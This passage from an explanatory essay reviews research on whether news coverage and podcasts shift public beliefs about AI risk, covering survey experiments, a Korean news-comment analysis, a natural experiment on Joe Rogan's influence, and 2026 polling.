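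The result was inconclusive for the belief closest to extinction, that humans might lose control of AI. An alarming article may make people more negative about AI in general more easily than it convinces them of a particular catastrophe. The reading had little or no effect on whether people expected AI to replace human workers, so it did not seem to displace that expectation.

The other 718 participants read neutral articles, in versions that either described AI as if it were a person or did not. Phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do" made almost no difference to their opinions. Nguyen's study found that journalists often present AI models as acting on their own. This evidence suggests that the habit affects opinions less than the article's topic does, though years of such language could still have an effect.

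*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers an event closer to a podcast. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard and then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

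Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people did not change their answer. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from ranges up to 20 points wide, so the median could only move in large steps.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
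| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

If newcomers are the easiest to persuade, a general-interest podcast could change more minds than a specialist newsletter whose readers have already heard the arguments. But the people in the study had chosen to attend a talk about the end of humanity, there was no comparison group, and some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Soares, who wanted to persuade them, also co-wrote the study. Two experts lowered their estimates, but that is too few to show that expertise makes people harder to persuade.

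### What Korean readers talked about

Some researchers have studied real coverage instead of running experiments. Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, applied the social amplification framework to South Korea, treating news outlets and readers' comments as separate amplification stations. They collected 56,468 articles about generative AI from the news portal Naver, published between January 2023 and June 2024, and 68,393 comments, with up to ten of the most-liked from each article.

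Software sorted the articles and comments by topic. The articles were mostly about business, with cloud computing, robots, chipmakers and share prices among the largest topics. The biggest topic in the comments was short selling (betting that a share price will fall), which many small investors blamed for holding back Korean chip companies. Other commenters wrote about phones, game regulation and money lost on cryptocurrency.

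Kim and Jung then compared the language of each set with descriptions of 22 risks from generative AI. Their similarity score is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for unrelated texts, and they treat 0.5 as the lowest meaningful score.

| Rank | News articles | Readers' comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity (0.58) | Misuse (0.51) |
| 2 | Misuse (0.56) | Industry disruption (0.51) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (0.52) | Governance (0.49) |
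| 4 | Governance (0.51) | Labour market (0.48) |
| 5 | Hallucination (0.51) | Leakage of information (0.48) |

Readers' comments were more about jobs, while the articles were more about cybersecurity. Kim and Jung conclude that the media amplified some risks but that this had only a limited influence on what the public discussed.

The conclusion is plausible, but the method can't establish it. People who comment on news sites aren't typical readers, and a reader can take in a warning about cybersecurity but choose to post a complaint about short sellers instead. The comparison also doesn't track whether comments changed after coverage did. None of the 22 risks was human extinction, although "governance" included problems with controlling AI. One commenter mentioned *The Terminator* and a world where machines keep people as servants.

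Kim and Jung also cite a 2024 study by Schwarz of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI. Videos that put more emphasis on the threat to society tended to get more views and comments. This is some evidence that alarm attracts an audience, but it doesn't show whether viewers believed what they heard.

### Why a correlation isn't enough

A survey might find that people who follow AI news are more worried about AI. The news may have worried them, but worried people may also seek out the news, or something else may cause both.

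Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 people have jobs that AI threatens (all the figures here are invented). Of those 200, 80% are worried about AI and 60% follow AI news. Of the other 800, 40% are worried and 20% follow the news. Suppose also that following the news has no effect on worry within either group. A survey of all 1,000 would still find that 57% of news followers were worried, compared with 44% of non-followers. The 13-point difference would come entirely from their jobs.

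Researchers can adjust for people's jobs if they ask about them, but they can't adjust for everything. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that whether people see AI as a risk or an opportunity is closely related to how useful they find it and how much they engage with it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may read more about AI and fear it less, which would hide any alarming effect of the news.

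Assigning people to different messages at random avoids this problem. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* describes such an experiment, which applies the amplification framework to generative AI but is about health advice.

### How to isolate the effect of a podcast

*The Joe Rogan Effect* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) studies how Joe Rogan's podcast affects voting. Researchers can't randomly assign half a country to listen to the podcast for a year, so the study uses Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) events as a substitute. Rogan is the best-known commentator for the UFC, which stages mixed martial arts events in different cities.

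The study first showed that UFC events attract listeners to Rogan's channels. In data tracking what people watched and heard online, an average of 0.5% of participants used one of his channels on a given day. In the 150 days after a UFC event in their county, young men's chance of doing so rose by about half a percentage point relative to other groups.

The researchers then looked at who voted in Republican rather than Democratic primaries. The UFC might choose cities that are already becoming more Republican, so comparing places with and without events would not be enough. They therefore also compared young men with young women and older voters in the same places:

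estimated effect = change in the gap between young men and young women − change in the gap between older men and older women

Suppose the Republican share rises by 4 points among young men and 1 point among young women after an event, relative to places without one, so the gap between them widens by 3 points. If the gap between older men and women widens by half a point, the estimated effect is 2.5 points.

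Across all elections, UFC events had no clear effect. But Rogan spoke favourably of Bernie Sanders before the 2016 and 2020 elections and of Donald Trump before the 2024 election. By this measure, UFC events moved young men about 1.5 points towards the Democrats in the Sanders primaries and about 2.5 points towards the Republicans in the Trump primaries.

This reversal is the strongest part of the study. Trump has close ties to the UFC, so the events might have won him votes without a podcast, but that would not explain the extra votes in Democratic primaries when Rogan liked Sanders. Boxing matches and NASCAR races had no similar effect. The size of the effect is harder to accept, because a small rise in daily listening seems to have changed a lot of votes. The tracking data also begin after the Sanders primaries, so the evidence of interest in Rogan for those years comes from Google searches.

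The study measured voting in party primaries, so it does not show that Rogan can change what people think about AI. Supporting a familiar candidate is much simpler than judging a forecast about superintelligence. But the same method could be used to study beliefs about AI. Rogan's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo came out on September 8, 2026, the day Coxon resigned. A researcher with enough survey data could check whether young men near recent UFC events became more worried about AI than young men elsewhere, again using women and older people for comparison. Coxon's warning reached the whole country, so most of its effect would cancel out in this comparison.

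### Did opinion change in September 2026?

Americans were worried about AI in the autumn of 2026. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

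To show a change, a pollster would need to have asked similar people the same question before and after September 8. No pollster seems to have published such a comparison. In earlier polls, about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Quinnipiac asked a different question, so its 73% does not show a rise of 13 points.

The best candidate may be a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of AI scientists and executives in May 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Kestin and Soares report that several surveys have asked whether people agree with it.

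| Who answered | When | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 US voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| 89 people at the Harvard event, before the talk | March 2026 | 93% |

The wording is identical, but the differences probably have more to do with who answered than with when they answered. Asking a national sample about the sentence again would allow a comparison with the 70% from 2023.

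Even then, a rise would not show that coverage caused it, because much else happened in those three years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the backlash against AI had until then centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Someone whose electricity bill has doubled may tell a pollster that AI is dangerous without having read anything about extinction. Direct experience can also make AI seem less dangerous. Axios points out that many Americans look at the AI they use and wonder what the fuss is about.

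A survey already under way on September 8 would help separate these causes. Power bills and job prospects hardly change in three days, so if people interviewed on September 10 were much more worried than similar people interviewed on September 7, the most likely reason would be Coxon's warning and the coverage of it. Interviewing the same people again in December would show whether the worry lasted.

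### From worry to action

Extinction may be a poor subject for campaigners who want people to act on their worries about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about extinction came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly things can grow, and struggle to connect with a danger unlike anything they have experienced.

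They also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through years of prominent warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose alongside news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Most of these researchers work for campaign groups that want stricter rules for AI, and their paper is partly an argument about strategy. But they believe extinction is a real risk, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail.

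This result seems to conflict with what happened in September 2026, when an extinction warning brought calls for new laws within days. Perhaps the summer's break-ins had given people the concrete example that earlier warnings lacked. Or perhaps the public had little to do with it, since politicians also watch the news and may respond to what they think voters care about before any poll has measured it.

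Coverage could therefore distract governments even if it doesn't distract readers, which is closer to what Lennard fears. Researchers could test this by counting bills and hearings on fraud, deepfakes, surveillance and data centres in the months before and after September 2026. If these fell while bills and hearings on extinction rose, and nothing else explained the fall, that would support the distraction argument, which now lacks such evidence. If both rose, extinction warnings may have helped the other causes.
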